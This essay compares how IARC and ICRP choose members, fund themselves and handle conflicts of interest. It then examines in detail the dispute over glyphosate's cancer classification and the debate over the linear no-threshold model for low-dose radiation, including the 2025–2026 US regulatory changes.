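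Both defences of IARC rest on what people have seen at meetings. Wild and Cogliano appealed to their own experience, and Pearce and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that members' vested interests had affected the outcome. Many in Pearce's group had served on Working Groups, so they knew the process well but were also vouching for their own conduct. A proper test would compare the positions of members who had written key studies with those of members who had not, and check whether the final classification would have changed without the first group. Outsiders cannot do this for the Monographs because IARC does not publish how members voted.

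### How ICRP chooses its members and pays its way

ICRP relies on a Main Commission and committees that serve four-year terms, rather than recruiting a new panel for every question. Members must declare their interests and withdraw from decisions that those interests affect. They are volunteers who sit as independent experts, not as representatives of their employers or countries.

The Main Commission's sitting members elect the next ones, and no government or outside body appoints any. ICRP (2025) describes the Commission as a "self-perpetuating board". Members vote by secret ballot, so they can oppose a colleague's reappointment privately, and the rules require some turnover. At the latest election, for the term that began in July 2025, five of the 13 people chosen were new to the Commission. The Chair and Vice-chair stayed. At that rate, replacing everybody would take about three terms,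 or 12 years.

This arrangement could be criticised as a closed circle. People tend to choose successors whose judgement they trust, and to trust those who agree with them. A scientist who thinks ICRP has overestimated or underestimated the risk of low doses needs the votes of the people who made that judgement to be elected. Turnover does not solve this, since new members may hold the same views as those they replace. Recruiting from many countries does not solve it either, though the present Commission has members from ten.

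Many members also work for organisations that have to apply ICRP's advice. The Chair, Werner Rühm, works at Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection. An official in that position gains nothing personally from a higher or lower limit, but may have good professional reasons to prefer rules that do not change. In 2007, ICRP gave the stability of national rules as a reason for keeping its dose limits. A commission of regulators and advisers could find that reason persuasive without being corrupt.

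ICRP's main protection against insularity is public consultation on every draft, which lets excluded critics put objections on the record. Other organisations in the field can also advise the Commission, attend committee meetings and sometimes provide Task Group members. Neither measure gives outsiders a vote in the Commission.

The Commission depends on donors as well. On its funding page, ICRP reports that voluntary contributions supplied 79 per cent of its regular income from 2016 to 2020, and royalties from its publications the other 21 per cent. According to the accounts in its annual report, ICRP received about 1.09 million Canadian dollars in contributions in 2025, or 87 per cent of its income, and 152,000 in royalties. The contributions came from governments, agencies, foundations, individuals and industry. Most of the money pays for meetings, publications and a small secretariat.

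ICRP accepts contributions only on the explicit condition that donors do not influence its programme of work or its choice of members. It publishes a breakdown of contributions by type of organisation and by region, and files its accounts with the Charity Commission for England and Wales. These measures protect it well against a donor who makes demands, since that would break a published condition, but less well against one who makes no demands and might stop giving. ICRP spent 75,000 dollars more than it received in 2025, so losing a few large contributors would strain its budget.

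IARC has a similar weakness, though its money comes mainly from governments. Pearce and colleagues reported in 2015 that the US National Cancer Institute was the main funder of the Monographs, through a grant that it renewed after scientific review. In his letter to the congressmen, Wild defended the glyphosate meeting and thanked the US National Institutes of Health for their support. Politicians might be able to influence that grant, although industry cannot.

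### What each design prevents and what it costs

IARC's rules prevent people with a declared stake from helping to decide a classification. Each Working Group also disbands after its volume, so the same people can't control classifications for decades. If IARC chooses a group badly, the damage is largely limited to the few agents that group reviewed, and a later group can review them again.

IARC's conflict-of-interest rules deprive it of the judgement of some of the people who know most. An Invited Specialist can explain why a result is misleading, but others decide how much weight to give the explanation. The arrangement also gives a lot of power to IARC's staff, who find the members, assess their interests and choose the chairs. The Working Group can propose a different Meeting Chair on the first day, but only from among the people the staff have already selected.

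ICRP's design keeps experienced people together to maintain a complicated system of doses, weights and limits, which a new panel every few months would struggle to do. Withdrawal works well when a decision affects only one or two members, such as a contract with a member's employer, but it works badly for a general dose limit, which affects hospitals, nuclear companies, regulators and almost everyone else who employs radiation specialists. If every member with such an interest withdrew, nobody would be left to vote.

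Letting the Commission elect its own members is harder to defend when it chooses a tolerable level of risk than when it estimates the risk per sievert. Radiation specialists are the right people to make the estimate, and they can recognise competence in a successor, but they have no special authority to say how many deaths a society should accept. Under the present rules, they also choose the people who will next review their answer. ICRP could keep its scientific committees as they are and have patients' groups, trade unions or governments nominate some of the people who choose the tolerable level. The Commission would lose some of the independence from governments that it has kept since 1928, and it would probably take longer to agree.

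A panel that classifies AI models could adopt IARC's Invited Specialist category almost unchanged, since many of the people who know a model best work for its developer. Excluding those employees from a panel that sets a threshold would only partly address conflicts of interest, because somebody would still have to decide who appoints the other members.

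## Glyphosate: why IARC and the regulators disagreed

Glyphosate, which Monsanto launched in 1974 as Roundup, is now the most widely used weedkiller in the world. It blocks a chemical pathway that plants need and people lack. In March 2015 an IARC Working Group classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer. The usual explanation, that IARC assesses hazards and regulators assess risks, accounts for only part of the conflict, because some regulators also assessed the hazard and still disagreed with IARC.

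### The 2015 classification

The Working Group followed the 2006 Preamble. According to IARC (2015), the group considered about 1,000 references and cited 269 in the finished monograph.

IARC graded the human evidence as limited. About half a dozen studies had looked at glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers of the lymphatic system. Most were case-control studies, in which researchers ask patients and people without the disease which pesticides they have used. Those in IARC's monograph include a 2003 study of American men by De Roos and colleagues and a 2008 Swedish study by Eriksson and colleagues. Most of the studies showed some association, though it was not always statistically significant.

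The Agricultural Health Study showed no increase in lymphoma among glyphosate users. American government scientists began it in the 1990s and have followed more than 50,000 farmers and pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina. The Working Group thought the follow-up was too short for this result to outweigh those of the other studies. When it pooled all the studies, the risk of lymphoma was about 30 per cent higher among people who had used glyphosate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 65 per cent.

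The group graded the animal evidence as sufficient. In one experiment with pure glyphosate, a rare kidney cancer became more common in male mice as the dose rose. In another, the same happened with a blood vessel cancer.

The mechanistic evidence was strong for two of the ten key characteristics of carcinogens, DNA damage and oxidative stress (a build-up of reactive molecules that can injure cells). According to a review of the monograph by Australia's pesticide regulator, APVMA, the Working Group thought that both could operate in people. Limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence were enough for Group 2A without the mechanistic evidence.

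### What the other bodies concluded

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) disagreed in November 2015, calling glyphosate unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Three more reviews followed: one by a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), one by the EPA, and one by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The table draws on FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026), which compares these reviews with IARC's.

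| Body | Question | Tumours in rodents | Damage to DNA | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer? | Sufficient evidence, from mice | Strong evidence | Probably carcinogenic |
| FAO/WHO panel, 2016 | Do traces in food pose a cancer risk? | None in rats; possible in mice at very high doses | None in mammals exposed by mouth | Unlikely to pose a risk through diet |
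| EPA, 2017 | Is glyphosate likely to cause cancer in people? | None that glyphosate caused | No mutations when swallowed | Not likely to be carcinogenic |
| ECHA, 2022 | Does glyphosate meet the EU's criteria for a carcinogen? | No convincing evidence | No mutations | No classification |

IARC and the regulators were closer on the human studies than their conclusions suggest. The EPA wrote that it could not reach any conclusion about lymphoma because the studies had conflicting results and weaknesses. An IARC Working Group could have described the same evidence as limited or inadequate. They disagreed much more about the rodent studies and the evidence on DNA damage.

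### Hazard and risk

The distinction between hazard and risk explains most of the conflict between IARC and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a panel whose task was to judge residues in food. In 2004 the panel found no evidence of cancer in long-term studies of mice and rats, but by 2016 it could no longer exclude cancer in mice at very high doses. David Eastmond, a toxicologist on the panel, told FactCheck.org that it considered such doses irrelevant to its decisions about diet. This conclusion is compatible with IARC's.

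The distinction explains much less of ECHA's disagreement with IARC. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee classifies hazards, using definitions borrowed from IARC, and it still saw no case for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Dose did influence the committee, which considered some extra kidney tumours in male mice of low relevance to people because the mice had received so much glyphosate. EFSA also expressed its 2015 conclusion in terms of hazard. The EPA considers realistic exposures when it regulates a pesticide, but its conclusion that glyphosate did not cause the tumours does not depend on those exposures.

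### Published and unpublished studies

Regulators read the full reports of studies that manufacturers commission to get a pesticide approved. IARC could use such a study only if enough of it was public. Some company studies of cancer in rodents were public only as summary tables in the online supplement to a journal article, and the Working Group left them out because the tables gave too little detail for independent assessment.

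This decision led to a dispute in October 2017, when Reuters compared a confidential draft of IARC's animal chapter with the published text. A copy of the story on the Genetic Literacy Project's website lists ten changes. In each, someone had deleted a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes tumours or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not find out who made the changes. According to Taylor's *WHO Cherry-Picked Data on Pesticide, Investigation Finds*, IARC answered that the differences centred on a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist. The Working Group had decided that the article gave too little information for anyone to check its conclusions.

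IARC's explanation is consistent with its rule on public evidence, and experts meet partly to correct their drafts. But the drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether that explanation applies to all ten changes.

The extra studies probably mattered most for the dispute over whether glyphosate damages DNA. Eastmond, who helped lead the FAO/WHO panel's work on mechanisms, thought the bodies disagreed partly because the published studies varied widely in quality and partly because only some reviewers had the manufacturers' data. When his panel focused on glyphosate taken by mouth, it found the evidence overwhelmingly against DNA damage.

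Even with access to the regulators' larger set of tumour studies, someone could still side with IARC. Portier (2020), in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, identified 21 long-term rodent studies from regulatory documents and reviews, reanalysed the 13 he considered good enough, and reported 37 statistically significant tumour findings. Portier was by then a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, so his reading needs the same caution as the company's.

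An AI panel would face the same choice about whether to use developers' private tests. Using them would give it more evidence, but it would have to ask the public to trust conclusions that outsiders could not check.

### Pure glyphosate and commercial products

Weedkillers such as Roundup contain glyphosate and other ingredients, including surfactants that make it more effective. Farmers use the complete product, while regulators' main cancer tests use glyphosate alone. If one of the other ingredients were harmful, IARC and the regulators could both be right, but about different substances.

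IARC rejects this explanation. The Working Group found strong evidence that both pure glyphosate and the commercial products damage DNA, and it based its animal grade on studies of pure glyphosate. The difference between pure glyphosate and the products therefore cannot explain the dispute over mouse tumours, and it explains less of the conflict than the other three proposed causes. It may explain a little of the dispute over DNA damage, because the Working Group considered many studies of commercial products that the regulators thought less relevant.

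### How to test the tumour counts

The deepest disagreement was about statistics. One of the experiments behind IARC's animal grade was a long-term feeding study in mice that Monsanto had completed by 1983. The Working Group could use it because the EPA had put its own reviews of the study online. The kidneys of the male mice gave these results:

| Glyphosate in feed | None | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
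| Mice examined | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Mice with a kidney tubule tumour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Whether the result in the table is statistically significant depends on the test. A trend test measures whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. The usual version, the Cochran–Armitage test, gives a probability of about 0.034 that chance would produce a trend at least this strong if glyphosate had no effect. That is below 0.05, the conventional cut-off for significance. An exact version, better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.065. Comparing only the highest dose with the untreated mice gives about 0.32.

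One tumour in an untreated mouse also made a large difference to the result. Pathologists found it only when they re-examined the kidneys, and without it the exact trend test would have given a p-value of about 0.02. The EPA cited this tumour when it concluded that there was no significant increase. It also noted that some of the mice had received unusually high doses.

Critics added that IARC had not allowed for the number of comparisons. Pathologists look for tumours in dozens of tissues, in both sexes and in several studies. If researchers run 20 independent tests on a harmless chemical, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

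1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or nearly two in three. Correcting for this makes false alarms rarer, but with only about 50 animals in each group it also makes a real effect easier to miss.

IARC's main defence is that untreated mice very rarely develop these tumours, so a few cases mean more than they would for a common tumour. It also says the cancers appeared without other signs of toxicity. Under its rules, two independent studies of one species count as sufficient evidence, and the Working Group had two, so it was allowed to choose "sufficient". But the two studies showed different cancers, and the kidney result was fragile, so another competent group could easily have chosen "limited". These differences of interpretation were the main cause of the conflict, because the regulators had the same mouse studies and drew the opposite conclusion.

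### Aaron Blair and the unpublished data

Aaron Blair, an epidemiologist from the US National Cancer Institute, chaired the 2015 meeting and was also a senior researcher on the Agricultural Health Study. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Blair had known of newer, unpublished results from the study, which showed no link between glyphosate and lymphoma. In March he had told Monsanto's lawyers under oath that these results would have made glyphosate less likely to meet IARC's criteria. The Working Group did not consider them because its rules excluded unpublished results.

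IARC told the US congressmen who had asked about the case that critics were quoting Blair selectively. Later in the testimony they quoted, a lawyer asked Blair whether anything Monsanto's side had shown him had changed the opinions about glyphosate and lymphoma that he held at the meeting, and he answered "No". Blair's two answers are compatible, because a scientist can accept that new data weaken a case and still think the evidence is limited.

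The researchers published the update online in November 2017 and in print in 2018. It covered 54,251 pesticide applicators, with a longer follow-up and more cancers than before. They compared the quarter of users with the highest exposure with applicators who had never used glyphosate:

- For non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the relative risk was 0.87, meaning 13 per cent fewer cases than among non-users. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 1.20, so the data fit a moderate decrease, no effect or a small increase.
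- For acute myeloid leukaemia, a rarer blood cancer, the relative risk was 2.44, with an interval from 0.94 to 6.32. This increase was not statistically significant.

The update substantially weakened IARC's earlier objection that the follow-up was too short. The study also has an advantage over the case-control studies because its participants reported their pesticide use before anyone knew who would develop cancer, so illness could not affect what they remembered.

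Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure to Glyphosate-Based Herbicides and Risk for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma*, combined the update with five case-control studies. They used the most heavily exposed group from each study where they could, and found that non-Hodgkin lymphoma was 41 per cent more common in the exposed groups than among non-users. Roughly 2 per cent of Americans develop the disease at some point, so an increase of that size would raise the lifetime risk to about 2.8 per cent.

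Luoping Zhang, who has testified for plaintiffs in glyphosate lawsuits, told FactCheck.org that the choice was common sense, because any real effect should be clearest at the highest exposure. The EPA questioned the choice in 2020, pointing out that the Agricultural Health Study, which it considered the largest and best, showed no rise in lymphoma with higher exposure. The EPA's objection is persuasive because the pooled increase comes from the studies more prone to memory errors, and combining them with a better study does not correct those errors.

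### Whether the new data would have changed the classification

IARC declined to speculate about this because, it said, a Working Group must weigh all the public evidence together. But its rules show what would have had to change.

If the update had persuaded the 2015 group to lower its grade for the human evidence from limited to inadequate, the provisional classification would have been Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", because the animal evidence was graded sufficient. Under the 2006 Preamble, the group could then have raised it to 2A if it found strong evidence that the mechanism also operated in people. The members believed they had such evidence, and the outcome would have depended on whether they thought it strong enough to justify the higher class.

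Under the 2019 Preamble's combination table, strong mechanistic evidence from human cells would keep glyphosate in Group 2A if either the human or the animal grade fell. A new working group would have to lower two of the three grades to move it to Group 2B.

The unpublished data could therefore have changed the grade for human evidence, but not necessarily the classification. Even a move to "inadequate" was uncertain in 2015, because the case-control studies would still have shown an association. The procedure was nevertheless weak, because the chairman knew of an important result that his colleagues could not consider, and IARC had no automatic way to reopen the question once the result was published. IARC could have named the forthcoming analysis in the monograph and committed to a short review on publication, while still considering only public evidence.

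### Ghost-writing and pressure on IARC

Lawsuits against Monsanto made many of its internal documents public. In one email, an employee suggested that the company had ghost-written a review that Gary Williams and two co-authors published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000. The review concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people. The journal retracted it in December 2025.

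The journal retracted the review partly because it relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Journal Retracts Key Paper Claiming Glyphosate Not Linked to Cancer* (2025). Common Dreams quotes the journal's statement that the review had a "significant impact on regulatory decision-making" for decades. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that Monsanto's contribution did not amount to authorship and was disclosed in the acknowledgments.

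The retraction is a good reason to distrust reviews that a manufacturer helped write, and it counts against any regulator that relied on this one. But it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. American government scientists run the Agricultural Health Study, and the statistical dispute over the mouse data is unchanged.

After the 2015 classification, Monsanto also attacked IARC directly. According to a briefing that IARC (2016) wrote for its member governments, the company called the finding "junk science", asked WHO to retract it and privately lobbied the EPA to reject it. Its lawyers subpoenaed American members of the Working Group for drafts and emails, and sent other members letters that IARC described as intimidating. Industry groups lobbied Congress to stop American funding for IARC.

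Monsanto also hired a consultancy to convene its own experts, many of whom had worked for the company before. The resulting paper, *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016), criticizes IARC's assessment and calls the experts "four independent expert panels" in its full title. IARC drew up this list to defend itself, but it cited published letters and official records for many of the items.

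The regulators' side also had conflicts of interest. Alan Boobis led the FAO/WHO panel and co-wrote the 2016 critique of hazard-only classification. He also held a senior post at the International Life Sciences Institute, which had accepted donations from Monsanto.

IARC exposed itself to criticism by asking its experts to withhold documents. Kelland's *WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents* describes a letter and an email in which IARC told the experts that it owned their working papers and asked them not to release any. Some of the experts worked for public universities or the EPA, which are subject to freedom of information laws. IARC said it had not told anyone to disobey those laws and wanted to protect open debate from outside interference. The subpoenas made that concern reasonable. But because of the secrecy, IARC could not prove its case when Reuters questioned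 the edits to the animal chapter.

### The lawsuits and Monsanto v. Durnell

People with lymphoma began suing Monsanto in large numbers after the classification. According to No-Till Farmer, more than 125,000 have sued since 2015, and in February 2026 Bayer proposed a $7.25 billion settlement.

A case from Missouri then reached the US Supreme Court. John Durnell had developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma and argued that Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. A jury agreed and awarded him more than $1 million, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Monsanto appealed, arguing that federal pesticide law bars states from requiring anything on a label "in addition to or different from" what the federal law requires.

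On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto. The Court treated the EPA's decision that Roundup needed no cancer warning as a binding federal requirement, which a jury applying state law could not override (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented, and the Court sent the case back to Missouri (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The ruling settles who decides what the label says but leaves open whether glyphosate causes cancer. It also makes the quality of the EPA's unfinished work more important. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's decision that glyphosate was safe, because the agency had not adequately considered the risks to people and endangered species. Food Safety Magazine reports that the EPA then withdrew the decision. In September 2026 the EPA and the US health department announced a plan to gather more information for a new risk assessment,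 which Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, expects in early 2027.

### New evidence since 2025

The most important new experiment came from the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, in June 2025. Its scientists exposed more than 1,000 rats to glyphosate or commercial weedkillers through drinking water, first their mothers' during pregnancy and then their own for two years. Environmental Health News' *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* reports higher rates of rare tumours, including leukaemia, in all exposed groups. The lowest dose matched the EU's acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If the result is right, it contradicts the argument that glyphosate causes tumours only at extreme doses.

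Other scientists have questioned the methods. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which led the latest EU safety review, wrote in July 2025 that the unusual design made the study hard to compare with earlier experiments, and that tests at far higher doses had not produced similar results. Boobis said the researchers had been very reluctant to let outsiders examine the raw data and tissue slides. The Ramazzini scientists could answer this criticism by opening their records. IARC demands this of industry, and it would be unfair to exempt them.

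ECHA's committee held a public consultation on the experiment in March 2026. On 8 September it concluded that the results did not change its 2022 decision (Henderson, 2026, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*). The committee promised to publish its reasons within a few months.

In late 2025, the US health department asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) to assess whether glyphosate causes cancer. NIEHS first planned to grade the evidence as IARC does, but dropped that step and turned the work into journal articles. It released three reviews in November 2026, and partisans on both sides said the reviews supported their view. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) said the findings mirrored IARC's. Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*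 (2026) said they basically agreed with the regulators.

The NIEHS reviewers found a positive association with blood cancers in the human studies but wrote that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out", which is close to IARC's definition of limited evidence. They concluded that the animal evidence suggested an association with cancer, which is weaker than IARC's claim that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. Overall, they thought glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", with effects that were generally small and not always repeated across studies. Their review supports IARC's human grade more than its animal grade. NIEHS abandoned its own grading, so readers have to compare its findings with IARC's grades themselves.

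IARC has not announced a new evaluation of glyphosate. Its advisers did not select the chemical for review in 2024, before the Ramazzini and NIEHS results appeared. Unless IARC decides that a review is urgent, the next Advisory Group will consider whether to recommend one in about 2029.

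## The dispute over radiation risk at low doses

ICRP sets its main limits at yearly doses too small for their harm to be measured directly. It therefore estimates the risk from what is observed at higher doses, using the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that any dose adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. Some scientists think LNT overstates the risk of small doses, while others think it understates it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider its use of LNT.

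### Why the risk is hard to measure

Cancer is so common that a small increase is hard to detect. About 20 per cent of Americans will die of a solid cancer (any cancer except those of the blood), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*.

Suppose researchers compare n people who each received a dose of D sieverts with n similar people who received none. At ICRP's round figure of 5 per cent per sievert, the risk of fatal cancer should be higher in the exposed group by 0.05D. Chance alone gives the difference between the groups a standard error of about √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n). For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

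n ≈ (2.8² × 0.32) / (0.05D)² ≈ 1,000 / D²

| Dose to each exposed person | Extra risk of fatal cancer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Sv | 5% | 1,000 |
| 100 mSv | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 0.05% | 10 million |
| 1 mSv | 0.005% | 1 billion |

Each time the dose falls by a factor of ten, a study must be a hundred times larger to measure the effect. To measure the effect of one year's exposure at the public dose limit, researchers would have to follow about a quarter of the world's population until death.

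Studying more people would not remove bias either. At 10 millisieverts, the expected difference between the two groups is 0.05 percentage points, and a slight difference in smoking could create or hide it.

### The linear model and its rivals

LNT can be written as

R(D) = βD

where R is the extra lifetime risk of fatal cancer, D the dose and β the slope, which ICRP puts at about 0.05 per sievert. The rival models roughly agree with it at high doses. The table shows what each would predict if 100,000 people received 10 millisieverts each. The figures are illustrative, and assume that 1 sievert received all at once adds a risk of 10 per cent.

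| Model | Risk at low doses | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from high doses | R = 0.1D | 100 |
| Lower slope at low doses | R = 0.05D | 50 |
| Threshold, here at 100 mSv | R = 0 | 0 |
| Higher slope at low doses, here doubled | R = 0.2D | 200 |
| Benefit from small doses (hormesis) | R is negative | Fewer than none |

The second row shows ICRP's version of LNT, which halves the slope for small or slowly delivered doses. About 20,000 of these people would die of solid cancer anyway, and chance would often raise or lower that number by more than 100, so counting the deaths could not distinguish between most of the models.

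Each model has some biological support. People who favour a threshold point out that cells repair damaged DNA and that the body destroys many cells it cannot repair. Supporters of hormesis argue that a little radiation stimulates these defences. Those who argue for a higher slope cite experiments in which cells that radiation missed behaved as though they had been hit. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a true threshold was unlikely, because it would require either repair to be perfect or single tracks of radiation to be harmless. That is a good argument against a risk of exactly zero, but it doesn't rule out a risk far below the straight line.

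### The atomic-bomb survivors

Ozasa and colleagues (2012), in *Studies of the Mortality of Atomic Bomb Survivors, Report 14*, analysed deaths among 86,611 survivors from 1950 to 2003, including 10,929 from solid cancer. For someone exposed at 30 who had reached 70, the death rate from solid cancer was 42 per cent higher per gray. For the radiation in these studies, a gray is roughly a sievert. The researchers' best estimate of a threshold dose was zero. The lowest dose range in which they found a statistically significant effect was 0 to 200 milligrays.

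ICRP concluded in 2007 that risk in the survivors is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect, so the data give LNT "considerable, although not decisive" support.

Later analyses complicate this. Jack Devanney, a blogger who opposes LNT, quotes reports by the survivor researchers from 2017 and 2022 that found upward curvature, meaning that risk climbs more steeply as the dose increases. The usual formula for such a curve is

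R(D) = αD + γD²

At small doses the squared term is close to zero, which leaves nearly a straight line with a lower slope, α. Curvature therefore supports a lower risk at low doses, but not necessarily a threshold. In the 2017 analysis, a model with no linear term fitted the data for men almost as well. If that model were correct, a hundredth of the dose would carry a ten-thousandth of the risk, which in practice is close to a threshold.

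Critics also object to using data from the atomic bomb survivors. The American Institute of Physics reports that Craig Little of the Health Physics Society told an NRC meeting in July 2025 that current standards rest on evidence from victims of very high doses. This is only partly right, since about four in five of the survivors in the 2012 analysis received less than 100 milligrays. But most of the statistical information comes from those with higher doses, and all of the survivors were exposed in an instant, so their data cannot show whether the same dose spread over 30 years does less harm.

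### INWORKS and other people exposed slowly

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), which IARC coordinates, addresses that question. Its researchers linked the dose records of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States to their causes of death. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation*, reported 28,089 deaths from solid cancer. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. When they included only doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per gray roughly doubled and became less certain.

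With a baseline risk of 20 per cent, an increase of 52 per cent per gray is very roughly 10 percentage points per sievert, or twice ICRP's round figure. INWORKS therefore counts against the view that slow exposure is much safer, and against ICRP's decision to halve the slope. In a 2024 report on blood cancers, the same team found that deaths from leukaemia, excluding the chronic lymphocytic type, rose by 268 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent interval of 113 to 455 per cent. The baseline risk is low, however, so the absolute increase is small, and the estimate rests on 771 deaths.

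The study can't exclude a threshold at, say, 10 or 20 millisieverts. The average worker had accumulated only about 20 milligrays, a dose at which the main estimate implies about 1 per cent more deaths from solid cancer. Devanney objects that the least exposed workers were mostly office staff, who drink and smoke less than manual workers, and that the researchers did not properly control for this. The researchers did check indirectly for the effect of smoking by leaving out cancers of the lung and its lining, which changed the result only modestly. Smoking also causes other cancers, so the check makes confounding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

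Devanney also calls the study circular, because the researchers added up each worker's doses and so assumed that only the total matters. This objection is weaker, because adding up doses does not force the slope to be positive. If slow exposure were harmless, the researchers should have found a slope near zero, unless some other factor produced a positive one. But they would miss any difference in risk between a worker who received 20 milligrays in a week and one who received the same dose over a career.

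Opponents of LNT prefer studies of people who show no visible harm, such as residents of Karunagappally, on a stretch of the Indian coast with naturally radioactive sand. *Background radiation and cancer incidence in Kerala, India* (Nair et al., 2009) followed about 70,000 of them and found no increase in cancer with dose. It estimated that cancer incidence fell by 13 per cent per gray, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 58 per cent to a rise of 46 per cent. The upper end is higher than the main estimate from the bomb survivors, so the Indian data fit LNT as well as they fit a threshold or a small benefit.

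### The American challenge from 2025

In 2015 three petitioners asked the NRC to stop basing its rules on LNT. They argued that low doses are beneficial, an idea known as hormesis, and wanted the limit for workers doubled to 100 millisieverts a year and the public limit raised to the same level. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

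In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, Trump told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American form of ICRP's optimisation. He also told it to consider "determinate" limits, below which a dose would need no further justification.

That July, Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, published *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public Based on Current Scientific Evidence*, a report by Wagner and colleagues. According to Devanney, the report made no recommendation on LNT. It proposed limits of 50 millisieverts a year for workers, with no requirement to reduce doses further, and 5 for the public. The proposed worker limit is already the American one, because the NRC never adopted the stricter limit ICRP recommended in 1990. The proposed public limit is five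 times the present one. By ICRP's risk estimate, 70 years at 5 millisieverts a year would give about 1 person in 57 a fatal cancer.

The Energy Department dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC was more cautious, proposing in July to keep a linear model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for regulatory use. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer. According to a 2020 analysis it cited, any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, well below the American limit for workers.

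The proposal replaces ALARA with what the NRC calls a graded approach, in which stricter measures apply as doses approach the limits. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that an operator would not have to reduce doses to the public below 0.25 millisieverts a year. Between 0.25 and 1 millisievert, it could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a reduction was worthwhile. In one such test, AIP reports, the NRC values each person-rem avoided (10 millisieverts to one person, or the same total spread over several) at $5,200. At the linear model's risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that is about $10 million for each death prevented, so the model would still determine how much protection is worth buying.

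The NRC objects to how companies and inspectors have applied ALARA. It argues that the test of reasonableness became an expectation that operators would take any available step, however small the benefit. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas much the same: "The 'reasonable' part got lost." But ICRP credits optimisation with most of the reduction in workers' doses, so the NRC would be removing the more effective part of the system.

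Nuclear plant operators, for example, now aim to keep the public dose from wastewater to about 0.03 millisieverts a year. Under the proposal, they would have to act only at 0.25 millisieverts. Under LNT, a lifetime at the lower dose adds a risk of about 1 in 9,500, compared with about 1 in 1,100 at the higher dose. Actual doses might not rise, since existing equipment would stay in place, but operators would have less reason to keep them down.

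McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the exposure standards for workers and the public were not changing. The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let companies apply for higher public limits case by case, and let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within limits.

The NRC expects the whole industry to save $9.53 million a year, which is modest when a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. Quicker approval of new reactor designs might be worth more, but the NRC could not quantify every benefit.

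The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (July 2026) listed the final rule as due on 31 December 2026. An earlier NRC schedule had listed 23 November.

### Critics who want lower limits

David Richardson, who led the 2023 INWORKS analysis, compares radiation with other workplace carcinogens. He told Pappas that a worker who received the American limit of 50 millisieverts every year would have a 20 per cent extra lifetime risk of cancer. America's workplace safety regulator treats 1 extra death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk, and its research institute advises reducing exposures that add more than 1 cancer per 10,000.

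ICRP's stricter limit doesn't meet these standards either. ICRP calculated in 1990 that a career at 20 millisieverts a year carries a 3.6 per cent risk of fatal cancer, which is 36 times the regulator's benchmark. The usual defence of the limit is that almost nobody receives the full dose every year. That is reasonable where employers must keep reducing doses, but less so in a country that is about to drop that duty.

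Richardson also belongs to ICRP's Committee 1, which advises on radiation risk, and another INWORKS author, Dominique Laurier, chairs it. This gives ICRP direct access to the people who know the study best, but they will help judge the importance of their own results.

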